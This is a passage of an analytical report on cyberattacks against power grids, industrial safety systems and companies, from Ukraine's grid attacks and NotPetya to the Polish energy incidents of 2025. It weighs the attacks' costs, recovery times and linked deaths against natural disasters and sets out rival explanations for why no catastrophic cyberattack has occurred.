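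That comparison leaves out the months of preparation before the final step. The faster attack also did less, taking one substation offline for one hour. In *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), Joe Slowik, who analysed the malware at the security company Dragos, called its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what it could have done. Its makers had built it to be adaptable, and Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* warned that they could use it against grids in other countries.

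Slowik later argued that the blackout was only the first step in a plan to cause physical damage. According to SecurityWeek, the malware included a tool that exploited a known flaw in Siemens protective relays, which detect dangerous currents and disconnect the line before equipment burns out. In Slowik's reconstruction, the attackers opened the breakers, erased the computers staff used to monitor the station, and then tried to disable the relays. Staff would have hurried to restore power manually, as their colleagues had done a year earlier, without knowing that the relays were disabled. An overload could then have damaged the station.

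The attempt to disable the relays failed. Dragos infers from the attackers' tools, and the order in which they used them, that their most likely aim was physical destruction. The inference is reasonable, since an attacker who wanted only a short blackout would not have needed a tool against relays. But disabling a relay does not itself break anything, so the plan also depended on what the staff did next and on the currents in the lines at that moment.

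In 2017 attackers installed malware, called Triton or Trisis, that let them reprogram the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the plant's ordinary controls and shut it down if, for example, the pressure rises too far. In August, while the attackers were at work, the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as they were designed to do. Investigators then found the malware. According to press reports, the intruders had been in the company's network since 2014. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

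Lee and Conway call Triton the first malware to target safety systems "with lethal intent". That intent is hard to establish because the operation stopped while the attackers were still working on the safety system. To kill anyone, they would also have had to push the plant into a dangerous state through its ordinary controls, and there is no public evidence that they tried. But it is hard to think of a harmless reason for a saboteur to want control of a safety system.

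### Ukraine's grid in wartime

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 gave Sandworm a reason to do as much damage as it could. In April it prepared Industroyer2, a new version of its malware, to attack high-voltage substations. Ukrainian defenders and the security company ESET found the malware and stopped the attack before the planned blackout. A Ukrainian energy official said that about two million people would have lost power. That figure assumes the attack would have worked as planned, and the 2016 case suggests that such attacks don't always do so.

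In October an attack did succeed. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) reconstructed it for the security company Mandiant in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*. The intruders were in the victim's network by June and may have had access to its control system for up to three months. A file dated 23 September suggests that they needed about two months to prepare the industrial part of the attack. On 10 October they cut the power by using the control system's own software, probably to open breakers at substations.

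Two days later the intruders erased computers in the company's office network but not the control system. Proska and colleagues found this odd, because the intruders had carefully removed their traces from the control system, and erasing it would have removed more. They suggest that different teams may not have coordinated. They also note that Sandworm's attacks had become simpler since 2015 and 2016, with fewer separate acts of sabotage in each. Simpler attacks are quicker to prepare and harder to detect, but they do less to hinder repair.

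### Malware beside missiles

The October outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including strikes on the same city. The barrage included 84 cruise missiles, according to Urgent Communications' *Sandworm cyberattackers down Ukrainian power grid during missile strikes*. The attackers may have waited for the strikes, since they seem to have had their commands ready more than two weeks earlier, but Proska and colleagues did not have enough evidence to say whether the timing was deliberate. Mandiant did not publish how many customers lost power or how long the outage lasted.

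The missiles had far larger effects. On 18 October 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that strikes since 10 October had destroyed 30% of Ukraine's power stations. On 17 November he said that more than ten million people had no electricity. As a rough comparison, if each of the 225,000 customers cut off in 2015 represented two and a half people, and all of them went without power for the full six hours, they lost about 3.4 million person-hours of electricity. If the ten million people in November 2022 went without power for only four hours, they lost 40 million person-hours, about twelve times as much, from a single wave of strikes.

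The difference in lasting damage is probably even greater. Staff can close an open breaker in minutes once they reach it, but a replacement for a destroyed transformer or turbine may take months to arrive. Russia has continued to rely on explosives. In January 2026, ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* quoted a New York Times report that Russia had intensified its campaign against Kyiv's heating and electricity during a deep freeze. That December, Russian hackers reportedly attacked the website of the city's electricity distributor, disrupting a service that residents used to cope with long outages caused by missile strikes (Industrial Cyber Brief's *Russian hackers named in attack on Kyiv electricity utility website* (2026), summarising a story in The Record).

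This comparison holds for a country already at war. A government that wants to harm a neighbour without starting a war cannot send cruise missiles, so it may choose a cyberattack even though the effect is weaker.

### Heat in winter: Lviv and Poland

The January 2024 attack on Lviv's heating company cut off heating and hot water to more than 600 apartment buildings for about two days. Security researchers, who named the malware FrostyGoop, reported that the intruders had probably got in in April 2023. The intruders sent commands that caused the heating controllers to report false measurements, so the system pumped cold water. They also replaced the controllers' software with an older version, which made it harder for staff to see what was happening. There is no sign that they tried to destroy the boilers or pipes.

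Poland had many smaller incidents before its first big one. UNITED24 Media lists intrusions at hydropower and wastewater plants, swimming pools and fountains in 2024 and 2025. It also reports that the authorities stopped an attack on a large city's water supply, "at the last minute" according to a deputy prime minister.

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident response team, compared the attacks to arson. Polish officials blamed Russia.

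At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. Many of these controllers still had their factory passwords. In two cases the attackers also deleted files that protective relays needed, which shut the relays down and kept them from restarting. The operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. Even if they had stopped all 30 farms, Poland's grid would have remained stable, because the farms supplied too small a share of its power.

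Intruders had been active on and off at the large heating plant since the spring, stealing passwords and showing particular interest in the industrial systems. In December they tried to run a wiper across the plant's computers, but security software blocked it. It is unclear how many homes would have lost heat if the wiper had run, since erasing computers does not necessarily stop a boiler. The attackers had not sent any harmful command to industrial equipment by the time the case ended.

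The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* made this case public only in August 2026. The attackers had reached the plant through one of the wind farms, over a private mobile network that both sites used. They began scanning that network on 18 December. On 29 December they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. They also disabled communication devices to slow the recovery.

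Staff started repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruder was still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Contractors were working at the plant that day, so the company first assumed one of them had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information, but CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks.

Companies have probably recorded other attacks as faults. Lee and Conway know of recent incidents in which the operators had kept too little data to tell whether hackers were involved. The public record therefore undercounts attacks, mainly small ones. A country would notice weeks without electricity, but investigators could mistake a single fatal explosion for an accident.

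### Cases from 2026

The first case of 2026 came on 3 January, when the power failed in Caracas as US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise we have". Unnamed officials later told The New York Times that a cyberattack had caused it, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated*. They said that power returned to most of the city within minutes, but that neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying went without it for up to three days.

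Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, points to photographs and videos of heavy physical damage at three or more substations. Hackers may have briefly cut power to most of the city while weapons caused the longer outages, which would fit both accounts, but this is a guess. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, stresses that nobody outside the operation knows what the military's hackers contributed. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) notes that Venezuela's grid was also exceptionally fragile, so the same operation might achieve less elsewhere.

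In July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days. The outage had no noticeable effect on national electricity supply, according to Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. Around the same time, a coordinated attack struck more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. The British government has not explained how the attackers stopped the plant, so the stage they reached is unknown. In December the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group that experts blame for earlier attacks on American water utilities, had begun a campaign against the energy sector and was becoming more destructive (Geller (2026), in *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers*).

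### Effort and effect compared

The table leaves out the 2026 attacks on American utilities. Preparation time runs from the first known activity to the attack, so the actual preparation may have taken longer.

| Case | Preparation | People affected | Duration | Physical damage | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, until 2010 | Years | None outside the plant | Repeated damage over months | About 1,000 centrifuges | Succeeded, including against protective equipment |
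| Ukraine, December 2015 | About nine months | 225,000 customers | 1–6 hours | Ruined communication devices | After hindering repair; no attempt on protective equipment |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Unclear | About a fifth of the city's consumption | 1 hour | None known | Failed to defeat protective relays |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Up to three years | None outside the plant | Plant shutdown | None known | While working on the safety system |
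| Industroyer2, Ukraine, April 2022 | At least weeks | None, by the official account | None | None known | Before the planned blackout |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | About four months | Part of one city; number unpublished | Unpublished | None known | After sending commands |
| Lviv, January 2024 | About nine months | More than 600 apartment buildings | About two days | None known | After sending commands |
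| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least three weeks | No customers | Loss of remote control only | Disabled controllers and some protective relays | After disabling some relays, without stopping generation |
| Large Polish heating plant, December 2025 | About nine months, possibly by two groups | No customers | None | None | Before any harmful command to equipment |
| Small Polish heating plant, December 2025 | 11 days | No customers | Brief plant outage | One ruined controller | After hindering repair |
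| Caracas, January 2026 | Unclear | Most of the city | Minutes; up to three days in places | Heavy, probably from weapons | Unclear |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Unclear | None noticeably | Plant offline for four days | Unpublished | Unclear |

Hackers have reportedly wrecked heavy machinery in two cases besides Stuxnet. A German government agency reported in 2014 that intruders had badly damaged a blast furnace, and in 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published video of a fire it said it had caused at an Iranian steelworks. Outsiders can check few of the details in either report.

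### Two readings of the record

James Lewis takes this history as proof that lasting physical effects are hard to achieve. He argued in his CSIS commentary that an attacker seeking a mass effect must either hit a few central targets, which companies protect best, or hit many small ones at once, which is hard to organise. He also cited the American survey of bombing in the Second World War, which found that production recovered much faster than planners had expected. The Polish case partly supports him. The attackers managed to hit 30 sites on one day, with some of the work automated, but the sites were too small to affect the grid.

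He also wrote in 2020 that most states, and all groups without a state behind them, could not cause physical damage "at any level". That claim has held up less well. Attackers who can ruin a controller by logging in with its factory password do not need rare skills to do so, though they still need such skills to turn a broken controller into a long blackout.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke similarly argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that a cyberattack changes the balance of power between two countries only if the harm is large and lasting, or if the attacker uses the brief disruption to do something else, normally with military force. The Caracas blackout fits this argument well, because a few minutes of darkness can help soldiers who are already on their way. No one has identified a comparable advantage that Russia gained from the blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

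Lee and Conway instead see the attacks as escalating. In their view, the quick recovery in 2015 is weak evidence about Ukraine's defences, because it depended on operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. They add that Dragos tracked five groups targeting industrial systems in 2018 and now tracks more than twenty. They are most worried by Pipedream, a set of tools that works on equipment from many industries and that investigators found before anyone had used it. Utilities were once hard to attack many at once because every site was different, but the spread of standard equipment is removing that protection.

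Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he benefits if utilities share his worry. He and Conway concede that part of the increase comes from better detection. The table gives them some independent support, since the shortest known preparation time fell from months in Ukraine to 11 days in Poland. But the effects have not grown. No later cyberattack is known for certain to have cut off more electricity customers than the 2015 attack, although a cyberattack in Caracas may have done so for a few minutes.

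The two readings differ most over the failures. The attempt on the relays in Kyiv did not work, the Saudi safety controllers shut down during the intrusion, and security software blocked the wiper in Poland. Attackers can rarely rehearse on the real equipment, so such mistakes are part of what makes these attacks difficult, though someone who puts the failures down to luck would expect a different result next time. Attackers can sometimes disable protective relays, as they did with some in Poland by deleting files. But there is no sign that they then tried to overload anything, and hackers did not burn out grid equipment in any of these cases. The lack of such damage is only moderate evidence that it is difficult to cause, because from 2022 Russia could destroy transformers with missiles and had less need to do it by computer.

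Manual control is a less reliable safeguard than it appears. It worked in Ukraine because staff were used to frequent equipment failures, and operators who seldom switch anything by hand could take longer to restore power. If Slowik is right about the 2016 attack, the attackers had learned from the first blackout and planned to exploit the operators' attempt to restore power by hand.

The longest public outage that hackers alone clearly caused in these cases was two days without heating in Lviv, far short of the weeks-long, nationwide outage that would count as a cyber catastrophe. Preparing attacks faster would not be enough to cause one, because attackers would also have to keep many sites out of action while staff reloaded backups and closed breakers. Destroying many large transformers could be enough, since a replacement can take a year or more to build and deliver. The attackers in Kyiv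 may have been attempting such damage, but they failed, and they targeted only one substation.

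## NotPetya and the size of cyber losses

The Russian military unit that attacked Kyiv's power grid in 2016 did far more economic damage the following year by erasing ordinary office computers rather than cutting power. Its NotPetya wiper, released on 27 June 2017, stopped ports, drug factories and parcel deliveries on several continents. Prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers over both attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

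### From a tax program to the world's ports

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how the attackers reportedly stole an employee's password at the company that made M.E.Doc and exploited a server that nobody had updated in four years. They then hid backdoors, or secret means of access, in the program's updates. Customers installed the updates as usual, and the attackers used the backdoors to deliver NotPetya.

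Once inside a company, the malware spread by itself using two tools. The first, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and kept it secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a fix for newer versions of Windows, but many companies had not installed it. The second tool, Mimikatz, extracts passwords from a computer's memory. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that installing the fix was not enough to stop the two tools combined. NotPetya could enter one machine without the fix, take a password from it and use that password to reach machines that had the fix. SecurityWeek reported that it infected about 10,000 computers in 90 seconds at the American drug company Merck.

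NotPetya was an act of sabotage made to look like ordinary crime. Victims saw a message demanding a Bitcoin payment to unlock their files, but paying was useless because the attackers had not designed NotPetya to keep track of the decryption keys.

The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's sea freight, had M.E.Doc installed on a computer in Odesa. Its IT managers had warned that the network was not divided into sections, a design that would have contained an infection. Maersk had budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, and the work did not count towards the IT executives' pay. NotPetya stopped 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, and later took bookings through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts.

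Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that determine which users can reach which systems. Each controller could restore itself from the others, and nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there before the malware arrived. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to Britain with it. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, although full recovery took nearly two months.

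Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* puts NotPetya's effect on profit at $250–300 million, or about 1% of the year's revenue. Steinberg and colleagues report that some employees suspected the true cost was higher.

### Why a weapon aimed at Ukraine hit other countries

Any foreign company that paid taxes in Ukraine was likely to have M.E.Doc on at least one computer. Because company networks cross borders, an infection in a branch office could spread to a head office on another continent. Merck's infection spread to 64 countries, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). The attack cost the advertising group WPP only about $15 million because the company had never fully integrated its systems.

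These companies also ran the same operating system with the same flaw. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers has said that cyber threats are generally correlated across firms because firms share vulnerabilities. A single piece of malware can stop factories in different countries on the same day, which a single fire rarely does.

It is unclear how much of this Russia intended. Crosignani and colleagues call the spread inadvertent, but Steinberg and colleagues think Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. NotPetya infected the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, which suggests that the attackers did not control where it went. But they had chosen to spread it through a program that foreign subsidiaries used to pay their taxes, so they could have foreseen much of the damage abroad. In his 2020 CSIS commentary, James Lewis inferred that advanced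 states keep their cyber weapons under close control, because there had been no accidental escalation. NotPetya is a poor example of such control, even though it started no wider conflict.

### Where the $10 billion comes from

The White House blamed Russia for NotPetya in a February 2018 statement that cited "billions of dollars in damage". It gave no more precise figure and no calculation that outsiders could check. The $10 billion figure became public that August, when the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that it came from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser during the attack, confirmed the figure to Greenberg.

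Even the loss at a single company depends on what one counts. Crosignani and colleagues list $670 million for Merck in 2017, including lost sales and repairs, while Steinberg and colleagues give $870 million. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. Several refused to pay because Merck's property policies excluded acts of war. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not cover NotPetya.

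In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher who collects estimates of cyber losses, tried to trace the $10 billion to particular victims. He found about $4.9 billion, including $1.7 billion at Merck, $1 billion at the delivery company FedEx and up to $560 million in Ukraine. He assumed that victims who had published no figure had lost little. This assumption is reasonable for large listed companies, which have to disclose serious losses, but less reasonable for hospitals, government offices and private firms.

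The total could also be too low. Crosignani and colleagues studied eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, and estimated that their customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the eight companies reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. If the White House figure leaves out these knock-on losses, the full cost was well above $10 billion. But some of these customers' lost sales probably went to their competitors, so the loss to the world economy was smaller than the sum of companies' losses.

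Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, estimated the total at between $3 billion and $57 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, rejects both ends as extreme outliers. The range is too wide to be much use to an insurer, but it shows roughly how uncertain the total is. Only the upper part of the range would reach the "tens of billions" in Pew's 2014 survey question.

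### Other costly incidents, including an accident

WannaCry, which also used EternalBlue, had struck six weeks before NotPetya. It locked files and demanded a ransom. It spread to up to 10,000 computers an hour and reached about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Johansmeyer puts the loss at $4 billion, using an estimate from Cyence, a company that models cyber risk. The loss could easily have been larger, but a British researcher noticed that the malware checked for a web address that did not exist, and when he registered the address, most of the spread stopped.

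In May 2021, criminals disrupted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million and that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026. The law firm paid more than four times as much, although far fewer people depend on it than on a fuel pipeline. Ransoms reflect what a victim is willing to pay, so they are a poor guide to the harm done to everyone else.

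In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a medical payments company owned by UnitedHealth. It handles a large share of American medical claims, and for weeks many pharmacies, doctors and hospitals struggled to get paid. Johansmeyer records the loss as $1.6 billion, the top of a range that UnitedHealth forecast that April. The company later put its own cost for the year at about $3.1 billion, which suggests that his figure is too low by roughly half, even without counting what doctors and hospitals lost.

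On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally caused an outage by releasing a faulty update to its security software. Because the software runs deep inside Windows, affected computers crashed whenever they started. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, compares cost estimates of $5.4 billion from the analytics firm Parametrix and $1.7 billion from Cyence. He prefers the lower one, partly because insurers told him privately that total losses were not far above the insured losses.

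CrowdStrike's update reached customers much as NotPetya had, through a supplier they trusted. The outage is therefore decent evidence of how many organisations one bad update can stop in a morning. But the update left their data intact, and CrowdStrike immediately explained how to fix the problem. An attacker who controlled the same update could have erased the computers and would not have provided a fix.

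The biggest known loss of 2025 came from an August attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, put the loss at £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), according to Risk & Insurance's *How 2025's Most Damaging Cyberattacks Exposed Digital Fragility*. Mastercard reports that production stopped for five weeks and that the attack affected more than 5,000 suppliers. An attack that April cost the retailer Marks & Spencer about £300 million in operating profit. Reliable totals for 2026 will take longer. Verizon (2026) left even 2025 out of the yearly comparisons in a study of insurance claims because 60% of that year's claims were still open.

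### Cyber losses beside natural disasters

Johansmeyer (2025) argues in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* that all these sums are small. He compares natural disasters with four cyber events of 2023 and 2024: the attack on Change Healthcare, the CrowdStrike outage, an attack on CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, and the mass theft of data through a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit. Together the four cost $8–10 billion, less than 2% of what natural disasters cost over the same two years ($280 billion in 2023 and $318 billion in 2024).

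Johansmeyer's numbers vary between publications. The estimates for the four cyber events in *Rewriting History* add up to only $5.3 billion, and *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer 2026), a set of slides, puts the natural disasters of 2024 at $635.8 billion, twice his earlier figure. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion. The highest available estimates for the four events, including $15.8 billion for MOVEit, which he considers far too high, add up to about $26 billion, still only around 4% of the lower figures for natural disasters.

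Johansmeyer's choice of events matters more. He borrows the word "catastrophe" from insurance, where it means a costly event with many victims, and sets the minimum loss at $800 million. A cyberattack can meet this standard without killing anyone or interrupting an essential service. He excludes the attack on Jaguar Land Rover for having too few victims, although by his own estimates it cost more than any of the four events. The requirement for many victims is hard to apply consistently. The attackers of Change Healthcare and CDK also broke into a single company in each case, and most of the other victims were harmed because they relied on that company, as Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers were.

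Johansmeyer also leaves out everyday crime and espionage. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity of all kinds cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, many times the cost of a typical event on his list. This supports Clapper's view that the main harm comes from a steady series of smaller attacks.

### The argument from reversibility

Johansmeyer attributes the gap to reversibility, how quickly and completely people can undo the damage. A disruption costs more the longer it lasts. After a cyberattack, technicians with a clean backup can copy it to thousands of machines, often from a few places. After a storm, crews have to reach every broken pole, clear the debris and replace the pole.

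*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) uses Hurricane Ida, which hit the United States in 2021, as its main example. The storm wrecked more than 5,000 transformers and 22,000 poles, along with about 26,000 stretches of power line, and 1.1 million people in Louisiana had no electricity for over a week. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, operators restored power within six hours because their lines and transformers were intact. On this account, physical damage matters much more than geographical reach. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian struck mainly Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion.

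The argument explains well why Maersk could replace 49,000 computers and servers in ten days. But Maersk's recovery would have taken longer if a power cut in Ghana had not kept its last domain controller offline during the attack. Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks without any reported damage to its machinery. Copying data is easy only for an organisation that still has a clean copy, knows how its systems fit together and can pay for the work. Johansmeyer accepts part of this, warning in *Bad decisions have consequences* (2025) that recovery from cyberattacks relies on insurance money, which a run of natural disasters could use up.

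Reversibility also doesn't help when an attack breaks equipment. If hackers burned out large transformers, crews would have to replace them, as they do after a hurricane. The word "always" in Johansmeyer's title therefore goes beyond his evidence, which comes almost entirely from attacks on data.

### What a short record can miss

The main objection to Johansmeyer's comparison is that cyber losses may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events make up most of the total. If so, a long run of modest losses is weak evidence of how large the worst one could be.

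His own data look heavy-tailed. *Rewriting History* lists 24 events since 1998 that together cost about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for 41% of the total. The average event cost $14.8 billion, about three times the median. Someone examining the list at the end of 2002 would have estimated a worst case of about $40 billion, but SoBig cost nearly twice that the following year.

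The early loss estimates are weak, however. Many of the largest come from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear, and published estimates for MyDoom range from $4 billion to $38.5 billion before adjusting for inflation. NotPetya is only tenth on the list, but if the early estimates are too high, it may have been the costliest attack so far, as the White House said, and the tail of the loss distribution is thinner than it appears. Johansmeyer stresses that no event since 2009 has reached the average loss for the whole period, which he attributes partly to better security.

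*Rewriting History* cites two scenarios with much larger losses than NotPetya's, both commissioned by Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. In the first, from 2015, malware damages generators and blacks out the north-eastern United States, at a cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In the second, from 2023, an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, 350 times the cost of NotPetya. Lloyd's also estimated that an attack on cloud computing services, which many companies rent instead of running their own computers, would cost $53 billion on average and up to $121.4 billion (Fortune, 2017).

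Johansmeyer finds the $3.5 trillion scenario unbelievable. It would cost more than ten times as much as all the cyber catastrophes he had counted combined, and over 80% as much as 23 years of natural disasters. These ratios show that such a loss would be unprecedented, but they don't rule it out. The scenario doesn't show that such a loss is likely either, because it assumes that the attack succeeds and estimates only the cost. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that most extreme scenarios are hard to compare because they differ in method, assumptions and scope.

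Both sides have a financial interest in how the risk is seen. Insurers at Lloyd's sell cover against the disasters in Lloyd's scenarios. Johansmeyer arranges some cyber reinsurance and argues that exaggerated fear keeps investors out of the market, so he gains if they come to see the risk as manageable.

A simple example shows how little the record can settle. Suppose that cyber events cost $10 billion in an ordinary year, but that each year carries a 2% chance of an attack costing $1 trillion. The true average is then about $30 billion a year:

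0.98 × $10 billion + 0.02 × $1,000 billion = $29.8 billion

The chance of seeing no such attack in the 27 years from 1998 to 2024 is 0.98^27, or about 58%. An observer would more likely than not see only ordinary years and conclude that the average was $10 billion, a third of the real figure.

By the same calculation, if a trillion-dollar attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, the probability of 27 years without one would be only about 6%. The quiet period is therefore good evidence against a rate of one such attack per decade, but almost no evidence against a rate of one every fifty years. The calculation assumes a constant risk, although far more of the economy depends on shared software today than in 1998.

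None of this proves that a trillion-dollar cyberattack can happen. If victims can always restore their systems within weeks, that limits losses, and the 2% in the example should be close to zero. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an attacker could keep many organisations at once from recovering, and a list of past losses is not enough to settle that.

### Deaths

In his 2020 commentary, Lewis wrote that "no one has ever died from a cyberattack". Since then, doctors and investigators have looked more closely at attacks on hospitals, where delayed care can kill patients even if the hackers never touch a medical device.

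The first widely reported death linked to a cyberattack came in September 2020, after ransomware disabled servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf. The hospital had stopped accepting emergency patients, so an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman with a life-threatening aneurysm to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. Her treatment started about an hour late, and she died. Newspapers called it the first death from a cyberattack. German prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but could not show that the delay had made a difference, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

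The evidence from London is stronger. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals there, and the hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The hospital did not say that the patient would otherwise have survived.

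Single cases rarely settle such questions, so researchers have compared death rates. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota studied patients who were already in American hospitals when a ransomware attack began, because an attack changes which patients arrive afterwards. Normally about 3 in 100 patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, die during a hospital stay. During an attack, about 4 in 100 died. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

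Not every study finds such an effect. Saira Ghafur and colleagues at Imperial College London found that English hospitals infected in the WannaCry attack had about 6% fewer admissions per day but no difference in mortality. WannaCry lasted only about a week, and many hospitals could postpone non-urgent care, so a small number of extra deaths would have been hard to detect. NotPetya may have had similar hidden effects. The Department of Justice says that Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost the computer systems it used for heart care, radiology and surgery for about a week. The department calls this a threat to public health but mentions no deaths.

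Lewis's sentence was probably false when he wrote it, since the Minnesota estimate includes attacks from before 2020. Still, no cyberattack is known to have killed people in large numbers. The 42 to 67 deaths are a total for many attacks over several years. That estimate leaves out younger patients and people in other countries, so the real number is likely to be higher. Death certificates record the illness and not the missing test result, so most of these deaths would never appear in a list of cyberattack victims.

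## Why no catastrophic cyberattack has happened

Hackers have stopped factories, closed supermarkets and delayed treatment that hospital patients needed, but they have not caused mass deaths or deprived a country of essential services for weeks. Scholars and officials have proposed four explanations:

- Difficulty: a catastrophic attack is very hard to carry out. If so, attempts should be slow and should often fail, even when a skilled state makes them in wartime.
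- Restraint: the states that could do it choose not to. If so, they should spy and carry out limited sabotage, but avoid destruction that might bring retaliation.
- Prevention: the warnings led governments and companies to repair their weaknesses. If so, those that spent little should have suffered far worse attacks than those that spent a lot.
- Lack of occasion: states are saving their most damaging attacks for a major war. If so, they should gain access in peacetime and use it when the fighting starts.

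Any of the four explanations would lead us to expect no catastrophic attack so far, so we cannot tell which is right from the absence of one. Several may be true at once. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which one of the conditions changed, such as when states that had been avoiding war with each other began fighting.

### Difficulty: speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma* compares hackers to undercover spies rather than bombers. Both must find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it and take control unnoticed, and keep control until the system does what they want. Discovery usually ends the operation, because the victim can arrest the spy or delete the malware. If the chosen method fails, a spy can still force a door or blackmail someone, but a hacker cannot force a program to obey.

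Maschmeyer argues that this secrecy makes it hard for attackers to combine speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation produces an effect after it starts, intensity is how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are, and control is the attacker's hold over the system and the effects that follow. Attackers who hurry learn less about the system and make more mistakes. Attacking more targets gives more people a chance to notice, and avoiding unwanted damage requires extra study or attacking fewer computers.

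He tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russia. Ukraine should have been an easy target, since Russian spies had penetrated its institutions and many of its plants used Russian technology.

| Operation | Preparation | Intensity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Severe but on few computers | Undone within 20 hours; no effect on the election |
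| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Severe, many people affected | Undone within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | The most severe of the five | Partly failed; undone within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | The most targets, moderate severity | Lasting damage, but it spread out of control |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Brief disruption |

Maschmeyer gives 19 months for the 2015 attack because he counts from the start of development. The first known intrusion came nine months before the blackout.

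NotPetya and BadRabbit, both from 2017, support him best. BadRabbit also locked files and demanded a ransom, and it used largely the same code as NotPetya. Its developers made the encryption reversible and spread the malware through a fake software update that victims had to click on. The operation took twice as long as NotPetya and achieved far less. Even so, 65% of the victims were in Russia, which is unexpected for a Russian attack with better control.

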